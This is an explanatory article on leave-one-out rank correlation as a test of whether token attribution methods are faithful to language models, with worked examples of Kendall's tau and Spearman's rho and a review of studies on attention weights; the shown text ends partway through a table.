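# Leave-one-out rank correlation as a test of whether token attributions are faithful

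## What is a faithful explanation, and why remove tokens to check one?

Leave-one-out rank correlation tests a kind of explanation of language models called an attribution, which gives each word or piece of a word in a text a score meant to show how much it contributed to the model's output. A researcher removes the words one at a time, records how much the output changes each time, and checks whether the words with the highest scores are also the ones whose removal changed the output most. Researchers have treated how well the two match as evidence of whether the attribution reflects what the model relied on.

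### A score on every word

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) trained a neural network to sort film reviews into positive and negative. One reviewer wondered after fifteen minutes whether to leave, and ended up calling the film "a waste of time". The network gave this review a 0.01 probability of being positive.

A network like this takes in text as tokens, which here are whole words; many current models also use pieces of words. The network first computes an unbounded number, the logit, and then converts it to a probability between 0 and 1. With two classes, the logit is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), so a probability of 0.01 corresponds to about −4.6 and a probability of 0.5 to zero. A model with more classes has a logit for each, and a model that predicts the next token has one for every token in its vocabulary. Researchers measure "the output"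 on either scale, and the choice affects how large an effect looks. A 0.01 rise in probability shifts the log-odds by 0.70 when it starts from 0.01, but by only 0.04 when it starts from 0.50.

An attribution assigns a score to each input token. In an invented example, the five tokens "what a waste of time" get scores of 0.05, 0.05, 0.70, 0.05 and 0.15. A heat map would show these scores as shading, darkest behind "waste". Some methods produce only positive scores, while others also give negative scores to tokens that pushed the output in the opposite direction.

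Several families of methods produce such scores. Jain and Wallace's network had an attention mechanism, a component that combines information from all positions in the text and gives each position a weight. The weights add up to one, and many researchers have read them as importance scores. Gradient methods take the derivative of the output with respect to the numbers that represent each token, which is the rate at which the output changes when those numbers change very slightly. A gradient holds only near the actual input, so integrated gradients accumulate it along a path from a baseline, such as a blank input, to the real one. Layer-wise relevance propagation works backwards from the output value, at each layer dividing the value among the units that fed into it, until it reaches the input. Robnik-Šikonja (2018) named this method and gradients as the usual basis for explaining neural image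 classifiers.

LIME and the Shapley-based methods don't need access to the inside of the network. LIME runs the model on many copies of the text with different words missing, fits a simple model to the results, and uses that model's coefficients as the scores. A Shapley value, a concept from cooperative game theory, is a token's effect averaged over all the orders in which the tokens could be added to the input. The number of possible subsets doubles with each extra token, so the exact calculation is impractical for all but short texts. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) uses sampling to estimate the values instead.

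Different attribution methods can rank the same tokens very differently. In 2021, Neely and colleagues found little correlation among a range of methods, a result cited in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023). Someone who wants to use a heat map therefore has to choose a method, and picking the one whose map looks right is a bad way to do it.

### Convincing is not the same as faithful

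*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two properties that earlier work often conflated. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process behind the model's output. An explanation can have either one without the other. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) states that a plausible explanation is convincing whether or not it is faithful, and whether or not the model was correct.

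In the film review, the network's own attention weights emphasise "waste", which most readers would find plausible. Jain and Wallace kept the rest of the network fixed and searched for a set of weights as different from these as possible. They found one that emphasises other tokens, including "was", and the probability stayed at 0.01. Readers would not find "was" a plausible reason for a bad review. The search shows that the network could produce the same output without focusing its attention on "waste", though it doesn't prove that "was" mattered. The plausibility of the original weights was therefore weak evidence about what produced the output.

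Jacovi and Goldberg extend this point with an imaginary system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. People who use it would do better at their task because they could spot wrong answers from the highlighted punctuation. But the highlights don't reflect how the system reached its answers, so even a successful user study cannot establish faithfulness. Their worst case is a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the plausible but unfaithful explanation that comes with it for the model's actual reasoning.

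An attribution can't be checked directly against the truth, because the network's computation doesn't include a list of how much each word counted. Anyone who holds the weights can inspect every multiplication, but somebody still has to summarize those operations as such a list, and researchers disagree about how to do it. Human annotators can't supply the list either. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. If annotators instead mark the words that *ought* to matter, their marks reflect plausibility, and they fail where an explanation would be most useful, when the model has made a mistake for reasons no annotator would think of. The problem remains with newer models. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, still says that researchers can assess faithfulness only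 through proxies, each with its own assumptions.

Research on images shows the risk of judging explanations by eye. Chaszczewicz recounts how researchers developed a series of gradient-based methods and compared the resulting maps by how clear they looked. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues applied the methods to networks with randomised weights and to networks trained on random labels. Only two of the methods fully passed these tests. The others produced maps that looked much the same as before, including neat outlines of a handwritten zero from a network that could not tell digits apart better than chance. Chaszczewicz rightly cautions that such a failure may reflect the structure of the network and the particular task, and does not prove that a method ignores the weights in general. Still, if a map hardly changes when the training is worthless, its clarity cannot come from what the network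 learned.

Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any explanation will ever be strictly faithful. An explanation is an approximation, so it loses information, and anyone who looks hard enough will always find an input where it fails. They ask for measures of how faithful an explanation is, rather than a yes-or-no judgment.

### Taking something away

An attribution is easier to check than most explanations because its scores have testable consequences. A high score on "waste" implies that the word mattered to the output, which we can test by deleting the word, running the model again, and seeing whether the output changes. The test doesn't need annotators to say which words should matter, and it works as well on wrong predictions as on right ones.

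The logic of removal is much older than neural networks. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) trace it to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which infers a cause by comparing cases with and without some circumstance. Psychologists call the mental version a subtractive counterfactual, as when someone asks whether a crash would have happened if the driver had taken the other road. Covert, Lundberg and Lee found the same principle in 26 existing explanation methods, including LIME and the Shapley-based ones. On their account, the methods differ in how they remove a feature, which aspect of the model's behaviour they measure afterwards, and how they turn the measurements into a score.

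They note that removing a feature shows what makes the *model* behave as it does. If deleting "insulin" from a hospital record changes a classifier's diagnosis, we learn something about the classifier but nothing about what made the patient ill. They also point out that it is not obvious how to remove one part of an input while keeping the rest. Some methods replace the feature with a neutral value, some average over values it could have taken, and some train a new model without the feature.

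Robnik-Sikonja and Kononenko (2008), in *Explaining Classifications For Individual Instances*, built an early general explanation method on this idea. They scored each feature of a case, such as a patient's age, by the difference between the classifier's prediction with that feature and its prediction without it. Most classifiers cannot run with a feature missing, so the method approximated the prediction without it by averaging predictions over the values the feature might have had.

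Part of an image can be removed almost literally, by covering it. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) tested whether an image classifier was locating the object in a photograph or relying on the surroundings. They covered one part of the picture after another with a grey square and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. Covering a dog's face sharply lowered the probability of "pomeranian", and if the dog's ball was still visible, the top label became "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the lettering produced the strongest response in the layer they were inspecting, but the output was most sensitive to the wheel. Strong activity inside a network therefore doesn't guarantee that the output depends on it, which is a good reason to intervene on the input instead of only looking at activations. They print only three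 photographs, so the evidence is illustrative.

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, brought the approach to language models, erasing words, parts of word vectors and units inside the network. Let S be −log P for the correct label with a word in place, and S′ the same quantity with the word erased. The word's importance is the relative change (S′ − S)/S, averaged over the test sentences that contain it. (Their printed formula has the opposite sign, but their reported scores follow this convention.) They trained three networks to rate the sentiment of film reviews, and "masterpiece" scored 104 in the strongest network and 3.3 in the weakest.

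They attribute such differences to architecture, because the stronger network has gates that control the flow of information and presumably help it focus on sentiment words. That may be right, but dividing by S also inflates the score when the model was already confident. A drop in probability from 0.99 to 0.35 gives a score of about 103, while a drop of the same proportion, from 0.60 to 0.21, gives about 2. Some of the gap between the networks could therefore come from a difference in confidence.

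Scores can also be negative, when removing a word raises the probability of the correct label. In "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", which human raters had marked as strongly positive, "bonehead" scored −0.82. Li and his co-authors used such cases for error analysis, to find words that mislead a model. This works because they measured the probability of the *correct* label. A test of faithfulness is about the output the model actually gave, right or wrong, so later work measures the change in that output instead.

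### From explanation to yardstick

Removing tokens is itself a way to explain a model, since a token's leave-one-out score, the change in output when only that token is removed, is an attribution. But researchers soon began to use removal to judge other explanations, and Zeiler and Fergus had already done an early version of this. Their main contribution was a technique for picturing what activates a given part of the network. When the grey square covered the region that one of these pictures had pointed to, activity in that part of the network fell, and they took this as validation of their other pictures too.

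Jain and Wallace made the check systematic. For each text, they computed the attention weights, deleted each word in turn, and used rank correlation to measure how well the order of the weights matched the order of the changes in output. They compared the weights with gradients in the same way. They call leave-one-out scores and gradients "themselves insufficient" for interpreting a neural network, but defend using them because each has a known meaning. A leave-one-out score of 0.3 means that the output moved by 0.3 when the word was deleted, whereas nobody had established what an attention weight of 0.3 means.

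That is a reasonable argument for making the comparison, but a weaker one for treating a low correlation as a failure of the attribution. A low correlation would show a failure only if the leave-one-out scores were close to the right answer, not just clear in meaning. Chaszczewicz reports Neely and colleagues' objection that judging one method by its agreement with another assumes the other is nearly ideal. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that removal tests of heat maps also assume that the parts of an input contribute independently of one another, an assumption they decline to endorse. Manna and Sett (2024), in *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations*, draw on earlier criticism to argue that such tests mostly measure how similar an explanation is to the test itself, which stands in for the missing ground truth. A method that returned the leave-one-out scores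 would get a perfect mark on every input in a leave-one-out comparison, whatever the network had done with the words.

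## How is the leave-one-out rank correlation computed?

The test takes a model, a text and an attribution for that text, and returns a number between −1 and 1. Jain and Wallace present it as a short algorithm. The text x has n tokens, and f(x) is the output of interest, such as the probability of the predicted class.

1. Run the model on the whole text and record f(x).
2. Remove one token, run the model on what remains and record the new output. Put the token back and do the same with the next one, until you have left out every token once.
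3. Subtract each new output from f(x). The difference for a token is its leave-one-out score.
4. Rank the tokens by leave-one-out score, then rank them again by attribution score.
5. Compute a rank correlation between the two orders.
6. Repeat all this for every text in the data set and average the correlations.

Step 2 reruns the model for each removed word, so any of its internal values can change. When Jain and Wallace removed a word, the model redistributed that word's attention weight among the remaining words, and the leave-one-out score included the effect of this shift. When they computed gradients, they held the attention weights fixed.

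### A five-word example

Suppose a sentiment classifier gives "The film was surprisingly good" a 0.90 probability of being positive, and removing each word in turn gives the following results.

| Token | Probability without it | Leave-one-out score | Rank | Attribution | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.890 | 0.010 | 4 | 0.05 | 4 |
| film | 0.880 | 0.020 | 3 | 0.20 | 2 |
| was | 0.895 | 0.005 | 5 | 0.02 | 5 |
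| surprisingly | 0.830 | 0.070 | 2 | 0.15 | 3 |
| good | 0.380 | 0.520 | 1 | 0.58 | 1 |

Kendall's tau, the usual coefficient, compares the tokens two at a time. A pair agrees if both lists put the same token higher, and disagrees if they put different tokens higher. With no ties,

τ = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / (n(n − 1)/2).

Five tokens make ten pairs. Nine of them agree, and the attribution ranks the tenth, "film" and "surprisingly", in the wrong order. Tau is therefore (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. The share of agreeing pairs is always (1 + τ)/2, so a tau of 0.3 means that 65% of pairs agree, and a tau of zero means that half do.

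Spearman's rho works from the distance between a token's two ranks. If d is that distance,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

"Film" and "surprisingly" are each one place out, so Σd² is 2 and rho is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Because rho squares the distances, one badly misplaced token lowers it more than it lowers tau. If the attribution had ranked "good" last and kept the other four tokens in the right order, four pairs would disagree, giving a tau of 0.2 and a rho of zero. A rho from one paper and a tau from another are therefore on different scales, even for the same pair of rankings.

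### Order or size?

Both coefficients depend only on the order of the scores, not their size. Suppose a second attribution gives 0.58 to "surprisingly", 0.20 to "good", 0.15 to "film", 0.05 to "The" and 0.02 to "was". It ranks the wrong word first by a wide margin, but again only one pair of words is in the wrong order, so tau is still 0.8 and rho is still 0.9.

Pearson's r does take size into account. It measures how close the two lists come to a straight-line relationship:

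r = Σ(a − ā)(d − d̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² · Σ(d − d̄)²),

where a now stands for the attribution scores, d for the leave-one-out scores, and ā and d̄ for their averages. For the attribution in the table r is 0.96. For the second attribution it is 0.12.

Pearson's r makes sense when the scores should be proportional to changes in the output. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) ran an early test of this kind in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*. They built networks that add up features, each multiplied by a coefficient computed for the particular input. They then removed features, measured the drop in the probability of the predicted class, and correlated the drops with the relevance scores. Later descriptions usually treat this correlation as Pearson's r. If the coefficients stayed fixed, setting one feature to zero would lower the sum by exactly that feature's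 contribution, so the scores and the drops should match in size as well as in order. The match is only approximate, because removing a feature can change the coefficients and because the probability isn't linear in the sum.

Attention weights aren't meant to equal the change in output when a token is removed, so comparing only the order is a fairer test of them. However, a rank correlation gives a tiny difference between "The" and "was" the same weight as a large one between "good" and "surprisingly". In long texts, most pairs differ only slightly, which is one reason a score can fall without the attributions being less faithful.

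### Ties

The simple formula assumes that no two tokens have equal scores. Some attributions break this assumption on purpose, by giving most tokens a score of exactly zero. The variant tau-b adjusts the denominator for ties, and it is the default in SciPy, a widely used Python library for scientific computing. Let P be the number of agreeing pairs, Q the number of disagreeing pairs, T the number tied only in the first list and U the number tied only in the second. Then

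τ_b = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + T)(P + Q + U)).

Pairs that are tied in both lists drop out, and without ties the formula reduces to the simple one.

The adjustment doesn't remove all the effects of ties. Suppose an attribution gives "good" a score of 1 and the other four words zero. It ranks the most important word first and puts no pair in the wrong order, but six of its ten pairs are tied. Its tau-b is 4/√(4 × 10), or 0.63, lower than the 0.8 for the attribution with one pair in the wrong order. A sparse explanation can't reach 1 unless the leave-one-out scores are tied for the same pairs. If every token has the same score, the denominator is zero and the coefficient is undefined.

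### From one text to a data set

A single tau from a short text is weak evidence that an attribution agrees with the leave-one-out ranking. Five tokens can be ranked in 120 ways, and five of those rankings match the leave-one-out ranking on at least nine of the ten pairs of tokens, which gives a tau of 0.8 or higher. A random ranking would therefore score that high about once in 24 attempts. In a longer text, a random ranking's tau is usually much closer to zero. The film reviews in one of Jain and Wallace's data sets average 179 words, and at that length a tau of only 0.10 is statistically significant at the 5% level.

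Jain and Wallace report the mean and standard deviation of tau for each data set, usually by class, along with the fraction of texts in which the correlation is significant. They warn that this fraction depends largely on text length. A high fraction means that the agreement is probably not due to chance, but the agreement can still be weak.

The usual average weights every text equally, regardless of length. This seems reasonable for measuring how well an attribution does on a typical text, but it gives the noisy correlations from short texts as much influence as the steadier ones from long texts. The spread of the correlations and the number of texts are therefore worth reporting too.

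### Choices that change the number

Two researchers can follow all six steps on the same model and still get different values, because the steps don't specify how to remove a token, what to measure, or what to count as a token. For example, replacing a word with a blank can give a different ranking from deleting it.

Removing a token can raise or lower a class's probability, so the change can be measured as signed or absolute. Jain and Wallace use total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new probabilities of all classes. With two classes, this equals the absolute change in either class's probability. It has no sign, which suits attention weights because they can't be negative. The choice between signed and absolute change matters a good deal for attributions with negative scores.

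Suppose that removing "surprisingly" had raised the probability by 0.07, perhaps because the word implies low expectations, and that an attribution had correctly given it a negative score, −0.15. The other scores stay as in the table. With signed changes, "surprisingly" ranks last in both lists and tau is 1.0. With absolute changes, it ranks second in the leave-one-out list but still last in the attribution list, so three pairs disagree and tau falls to 0.4. Taking the absolute value of the attribution as well raises tau to 0.8.

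**Probability or logit.** When there are two classes and the changes are signed, this choice doesn't affect tau or rho, but it can change Pearson's r. The log-odds always rise when the probability rises, so the tokens have the same order on either scale.

Ranking tokens by absolute change in probability can give a different order from ranking them by absolute change in log-odds. Starting from a probability of 0.90, a fall to 0.84 changes the probability more than a rise to 0.95 does (0.06 compared with 0.05), but the rise changes the log-odds more (0.75 compared with 0.54). With three or more classes, even signed changes in logit and probability can give different orders, because a class's probability depends on the logits of all the classes. If removing a token lowers every logit by 1, the chosen class's logit drops by 1 but its probability stays the same.

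A test of faithfulness should use the class the model predicted. Using the true class instead changes the values only when the prediction is wrong. Whichever class is used, the attribution and the leave-one-out scores must both refer to it. In a two-class model, every drop for "positive" is an equal rise for "negative", so comparing an attribution for one class with signed drops for the other turns a tau of 0.8 into −0.8.

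Total variation distance covers all the classes, so there is no need to choose one, but it also counts changes unrelated to the prediction. If a model's probabilities for three classes go from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, the distance is 0.2 even though the predicted class's probability is still 0.6.

The test can be run on whole words or on word pieces. A tokenizer might split "surprisingly" into "surprising" and "ly". Removing only "ly" leaves most of the meaning in place, so a test on word pieces will have different scores, and a different number of items, from a test on whole words. To test whole words, a researcher has to remove all the pieces of a word together. The software library Captum supports this. Its *Feature Ablation* page explains that a user can group features, and that each feature in a group then gets the same score, equal to the effect of removing the whole group.

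The token attributions also have to be converted to word scores, and the choice of method can change the ranking. If the two pieces of "surprisingly" score 0.12 and 0.11, adding them gives 0.23, which ranks the word above "film" at 0.20. Taking the larger score instead gives 0.12, which ranks it below.

**Special tokens.** Many models add a marker to the beginning and end of each text. An attribution may give these markers a score, sometimes a high one, even though they aren't part of the original text. If the attribution in the table also covered an end marker and ranked it first, but removing the marker had less effect than removing any of the words, the marker would add five pairs, all of them disagreements. Tau would drop from 0.8 to 0.2, even though the ranking of the words hadn't changed.

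A paper that reports "correlation with leave-one-out" without these details omits much of what readers need to interpret the number. It is safe to compare attributions scored by the same code on the same model and texts, but much riskier to compare values across papers. Even with the same code, a choice such as using the absolute change can favour one kind of attribution over another.

### The version in ferret

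Many researchers use existing code for this computation. *ferret* (Attanasio, Pastor and colleagues, 2022) is an open-source Python library that runs several attribution methods on a text classifier and evaluates the results. It works with transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, and can load them from Hugging Face's public collection. Leave-one-out rank correlation is one of its three measures of faithfulness, and appears as "taucorr_loo" in the output tables and as tau-LOO in the documentation.

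The source code of ferret specifies most of the choices above. It records the probability of a target class that the user names, drops the first and last special tokens by default, and deletes the remaining tokens one at a time. These are the model's own tokens, so a long word may count as several. It then computes the signed decrease in probability for each deletion and passes these decreases and the attribution to SciPy's function for Kendall's tau. It uses that function's default settings, so the result is tau-b. It keeps the coefficient and discards the result of the significance test.

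For models that label every token separately, such as those that pick out names, the code replaces the token with a mask token (a placeholder) instead of deleting it. When the code does delete a token, it turns the remaining tokens back into text before running the model. The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, then splits that text again and may divide it differently from before, especially if the deleted token came from the middle of a word. If it does, the input to the second run differs from the first by more than one token.

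Manna and Sett ran the library with its default settings, so their leave-one-out values are signed changes in probability, whereas Jain and Wallace's are unsigned and come from a different kind of network.

Attanasio and colleagues demonstrate the measure on the sentence "Great movie for a great nap!" The sentence is sarcastic, but their classifier gives it a 0.92 probability of being positive. Its seven tokens form 21 pairs. Assuming no ties in the unrounded scores, we can calculate from the published values how many pairs agreed.

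| Attribution method | Tau | Agreeing pairs out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients × input | 0.52 | 16 |
| SHAP (a Shapley-based method) | 0.43 | 15 |
| Gradient | 0.05 | 11 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.14 | 9 |
| LIME | −0.33 | 7 |
| Gradient × input | −0.81 | 2 |

"× input" means the method multiplies each gradient by the numbers that represent the token. The top two methods differ by a single pair, far too little to choose between them. The top method also gives all seven tokens a negative score. Taken literally, this means every token pushed the model away from the answer it gave with 92% probability. The correlation doesn't reflect this because adding the same constant to every score doesn't change their order.

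Attanasio and colleagues prefer SHAP anyway, because it does better on two tests that remove or keep several tokens at once. Integrated gradients × input scored exactly 0.00 and 1.00 on those tests. ferret's current code returns these values when an attribution has no positive scores, so the tests probably had nothing to remove.

The *ferret* paper calls leave-one-out scores a simple measure of importance "under the linearity assumption", meaning that each token contributes independently of the others. It describes a coefficient close to 1 as "higher faithfulness to LOO", which is a narrower claim than faithfulness to the model, although the library lists the measure under faithfulness without that qualification.

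### What it costs

A text of n tokens needs n + 1 runs of the model, one on the full text and one with each token removed. The five-word sentence needs six. An average review in Jain and Wallace's film data needs 180, and an average hospital discharge summary in their anaemia data (2,188 words) needs 2,189. The anaemia test set contains 1,262 summaries, so it needs about 2.8 million runs. Each run also takes longer when the text is longer, so the total work grows at least with the square of the length.

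The runs are independent, so a computer can process many at once. ferret does this in batches on a graphics processor, though its code includes a comment warning that very long inputs produce many samples. Ranking and correlating the scores takes almost no time in comparison.

Leave-one-out scores for twenty tokens need 21 runs of the network, one on the full text and one with each token removed. An exact Shapley calculation needs 32 runs for five tokens and more than a million for twenty. A plain gradient needs only one forward pass and one backward pass, whatever the length of the text. The leave-one-out test needs relatively few runs because it never removes two tokens at once, and the small amount of compute is a large part of its appeal.

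### When the model writes text

So far f(x) has been the probability of a class, but a model that generates text has no short list of classes. Jain and Wallace left such tasks for future work, reasoning that people more often want explanations of classifiers than of translations. Attanasio and colleagues also limited their library to classification. For generation, they point to the Inseq library, which at the time had attribution methods but no built-in evaluation metrics.

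The simplest solution is to explain one generated token at a time, treating every token in the vocabulary as a class. If the model continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris", then f(x) is the probability or logit of "Paris", and the leave-one-out score of "France" is how far that value falls when "France" is missing. ReAGent, an attribution method in Inseq, uses the same kind of output. It scores a token by how much the prediction's probability drops when that token is replaced with a plausible alternative from a language model.

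To explain a whole response, a researcher can hold the original response fixed and ask how probable it is with and without each token of the prompt. The probability of a response y is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the part of the response before it. Products of many probabilities become extremely small, so it is easier to add logarithms:

f(x) = log P(y₁ | x) + log P(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log P(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁).

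Suppose a response has two tokens with probabilities 0.8 and 0.5, and removing a word from the prompt lowers these to 0.2 and 0.4. The probability of the response falls from 0.40 to 0.08, and the word's leave-one-out score is log 0.40 − log 0.08, or 1.61. Most of this, 1.39, comes from the first token. Dividing by the number of tokens in the response would make the scores smaller without changing the ranking of the words.

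This needs no more runs than before, since one pass over the prompt and the fixed response gives the probabilities of all the response tokens. But when a prompt token is removed, the earlier response tokens stay in the context and can supply the missing information. Once the response contains "Paris", the model may hardly need "France" to finish the sentence, so the later tokens make the prompt look less important than it was at the start of the response.

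The alternative is to have the model write a new response after each removal and measure how much it differs from the original. This is closer to what a user would notice, but it requires n + 1 complete generations and a measure of how similar two texts are. If the model picks its words partly at random, responses will differ even when the prompt is the same, and the researcher has to separate that variation from the effect of the missing token.

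## What has the test been used to show?

The leave-one-out correlation became widely known through a dispute over attention heat maps. By 2019 many papers presented a network's attention weights, explicitly or implicitly, as the reasons for its output. Jain and Wallace argued that if this were right, the weights should correlate with other measures of a word's importance, and very different weights should produce a different prediction. They tested the first expectation with the leave-one-out correlation and the second with their search for weights that emphasise "was" instead of "waste".

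### Attention against leave-one-out scores

Their main model was a BiLSTM, a network that reads a text word by word in both directions and stores a vector at each position. It bases its output on the attention-weighted sum of these vectors. A heat map shades each word by the weight at its position, but the vector there may carry information from any word in the text. For comparison, they trained a simpler "average" network that also uses attention, but each of its vectors depends on a single word.

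Seven of their data sets have two classes. They cover film reviews (single sentences in SST, whole reviews in IMDB), tweets that may mention a bad reaction to a drug, newsgroup posts about baseball or hockey, world or business news, and hospital discharge summaries for diabetes and for two types of anaemia. CNN and bAbI are question-answering tasks, the first based on news articles and the second on short artificial stories. The task in SNLI is to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither.

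The table gives the mean Kendall's tau between the attention weights and each measure of importance. A range covers the classes of a data set or, for bAbI, its three tasks.

| Data set | Average words | Leave-one-out, BiLSTM | Gradients, BiLSTM | Gradients, average network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 19 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.38–0.40 | 0.69 |
| IMDB | 179 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Drug-reaction tweets | 20 | 0.29–0.40 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
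| 20 Newsgroups | 115 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 |
| AG News | 36 | 0.32–0.35 | 0.35–0.42 | 0.75–0.77 |
| Diabetes | 1,858 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 |
| Anaemia | 2,188 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.42–0.43 | 0.81 |
| CNN | 761 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| bAbI | 8–421 | 0.11–0.31 | 0.17–0.30 | 0.66–0.84 |
| SNLI | 14 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.36–0.42 | 0.53–0.59 |

For the BiLSTM, every mean correlation with leave-one-out is positive, but none exceeds 0.44. At 0.44, the two rankings order 72% of word pairs the same way. On the baseball posts, where the correlation is 0.05, they do so for about 53%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Jain and Wallace expected closer agreement where a few words strongly indicate the answer. The tweets fit this expectation, with a correlation of 0.40 for those in the drug-reaction class and 0.29 for the rest. The diabetes summaries don't, with 0.38 for patients who have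 the diagnosis and 0.44 for those without it.

The average network's mean correlation with leave-one-out was about 0.375 higher than the BiLSTM's, averaged over the data sets. Jain and Wallace suspect this is because the BiLSTM mixes the words together before attention weighs them. They acknowledge that many irrelevant words may add noise to tau, but argue that if noise alone kept the BiLSTM's scores low, it should have lowered the average network's scores too.

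That is a good answer to the worry about noise, but it doesn't show which of the two rankings got worse. Words interact far less in the average network, so both its leave-one-out scores and its attention weights are easier to trust. Moving to the BiLSTM may have made both less reliable, and the correlation doesn't show how much of the fall comes from each.

Jain and Wallace also compared leave-one-out scores with gradients. Except on SNLI, tau between these two was on average more than 0.2 higher than tau between leave-one-out and attention, which made attention look like the outlier. But gradients and leave-one-out scores both describe what happens when one word changes and the others stay the same. Both could therefore miss the same thing, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement between two unrelated methods would be.

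They write that they don't mean to imply that leave-one-out scores and gradients are ideal or "should be considered 'ground truth'", and they concede that how strong the correlation should be is subjective. But they argue that attention correlates poorly with more than one such measure, and that this should worry anyone who presents attention as an explanation.

Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace (2019), in *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks*, repeated the comparison on two sets of medical records, this time using only gradients. Mean taus ranged from 0.24 to 0.49 for the BiLSTM and from 0.55 to 0.89 for the simpler network. They concluded that attention weights should not in general count as explanations of clinical predictions.

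### What the critics accepted

In the best-known reply, *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) call the correlation part of the study "convincing" but object to the alternative weights for two reasons. Jain and Wallace had overridden the attention mechanism separately for each text, so they had not shown that any trained network would produce such weights. An explanation can also still be valid if a second one exists.

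One of their own checks does bear on the correlations. They retrained the BiLSTM with attention fixed to weight all words equally. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, fell only from 0.942 to 0.934 on 20 Newsgroups and from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News. They dropped both data sets, arguing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it".

20 Newsgroups has the lowest correlations in the table. The task's limited need for attention doesn't seem to explain them, because AG News needs attention just as little and its correlations are about the same as those on SST and IMDB. Dropping both data sets removes the most extreme figures but doesn't change the general pattern.

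Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested attention weights in a different way. They used the unchanged weights from a trained BiLSTM to weight the words in a simple network that processes each word without its neighbours. On the diabetes task, this network reached an F1 of 0.753 with the BiLSTM's weights, 0.699 when it learned its own and 0.404 with equal weights. On IMDB, the corresponding scores were 0.905, 0.888 and 0.863.

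So the weights contain information about which words are useful for the task, even on IMDB, where their tau with leave-one-out is only 0.30. The two findings are compatible because a word can help predict the label even if the BiLSTM didn't rely on it. A second network's success is therefore only weak evidence of how the first made its predictions.

### Using the test to recommend a method

A year later, *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) presented the same kind of correlation as evidence *for* a use of attention. Transformers apply attention in every layer, and information from different tokens mixes as it moves up, so the weights in a high layer refer to vectors that no longer correspond to single tokens. The paper proposed two ways to trace these weights back to the input.

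Attention rollout treats each weight as the proportion of information that passes along a connection. It multiplies the weights along each path from the output position down to a token, then adds the results. Attention flow treats each weight as a capacity, the most its connection can carry, and computes the largest total flow between the output position and the token. If two separate paths lead to a token, one with weights 0.5 and 0.4 and the other with weights 0.5 and 0.2, rollout gives 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3. Flow is limited by the smallest weight on each path, so it gives 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. The transformer's residual connections also carry each vector forward unchanged alongside the attention step. Both methods account for this by averaging the attention weights with a weight of 1 from each position to itself.

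To test the methods, they trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for instance, the model should rely on "key". They replaced each token in turn with a placeholder for unknown words, recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer, and computed Spearman's rho between these changes and each version of attention on 2,000 sentences. In the last layer, raw attention scored 0.29, rollout 0.71 and flow 0.70. They took this as evidence that rollout and flow better reflect how the tokens contribute to the output.

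The advantage depends on the layer. Raw attention in the first layer scored 0.69, almost as high as rollout in the last. First-layer rollout scored only 0.32, even though in that layer it differs from raw attention only in its adjustment for residual connections. That adjustment raises the weight that the classification marker, a special token where the model collects its answer, gives to itself, but it can't change the order of the other tokens. The fall from 0.69 to 0.32 therefore seems to come from the rank of this one token, which isn't part of the sentence.

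The evidence from token replacement also covers only one small model and one grammatical task. Abnar and Zuidema tested DistilBERT, a compact pretrained transformer, on 100 film-review sentences, but there they compared attention only with gradients. No version of attention had a rank correlation above 0.14 with the gradients in any layer they report.

*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) objects that rollout and flow were not evaluated independently of the network they were meant to explain, and were compared only with raw attention. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) describes rollout as a heuristic approximation of leave-one-out, limited because it ignores everything in the network except attention. If so, a high correlation shows that the approximation worked, but doesn't show whether leave-one-out was the right target.

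### When the methods disagree with one another

In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, a fuller version of their 2021 workshop paper, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) questioned the practice of judging attention by its agreement with other attributions. They trained DistilBERT and a BiLSTM on five data sets, two of film reviews and three of sentence pairs that the model must compare. They then computed the mean tau between each pair of six explanations on 500 texts from each data set. One explanation was attention, using rollout for DistilBERT and raw weights for the BiLSTM. The other five were LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT (which compares activity inside the network with activity on a reference input) and two versions of SHAP, one built on integrated gradients and the other on DeepLIFT.

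| Explanations compared | DistilBERT | BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and each of the other five | 0.05–0.27 | 0.01–0.32 |
| LIME and integrated gradients | 0.11–0.29 | 0.21–0.65 |
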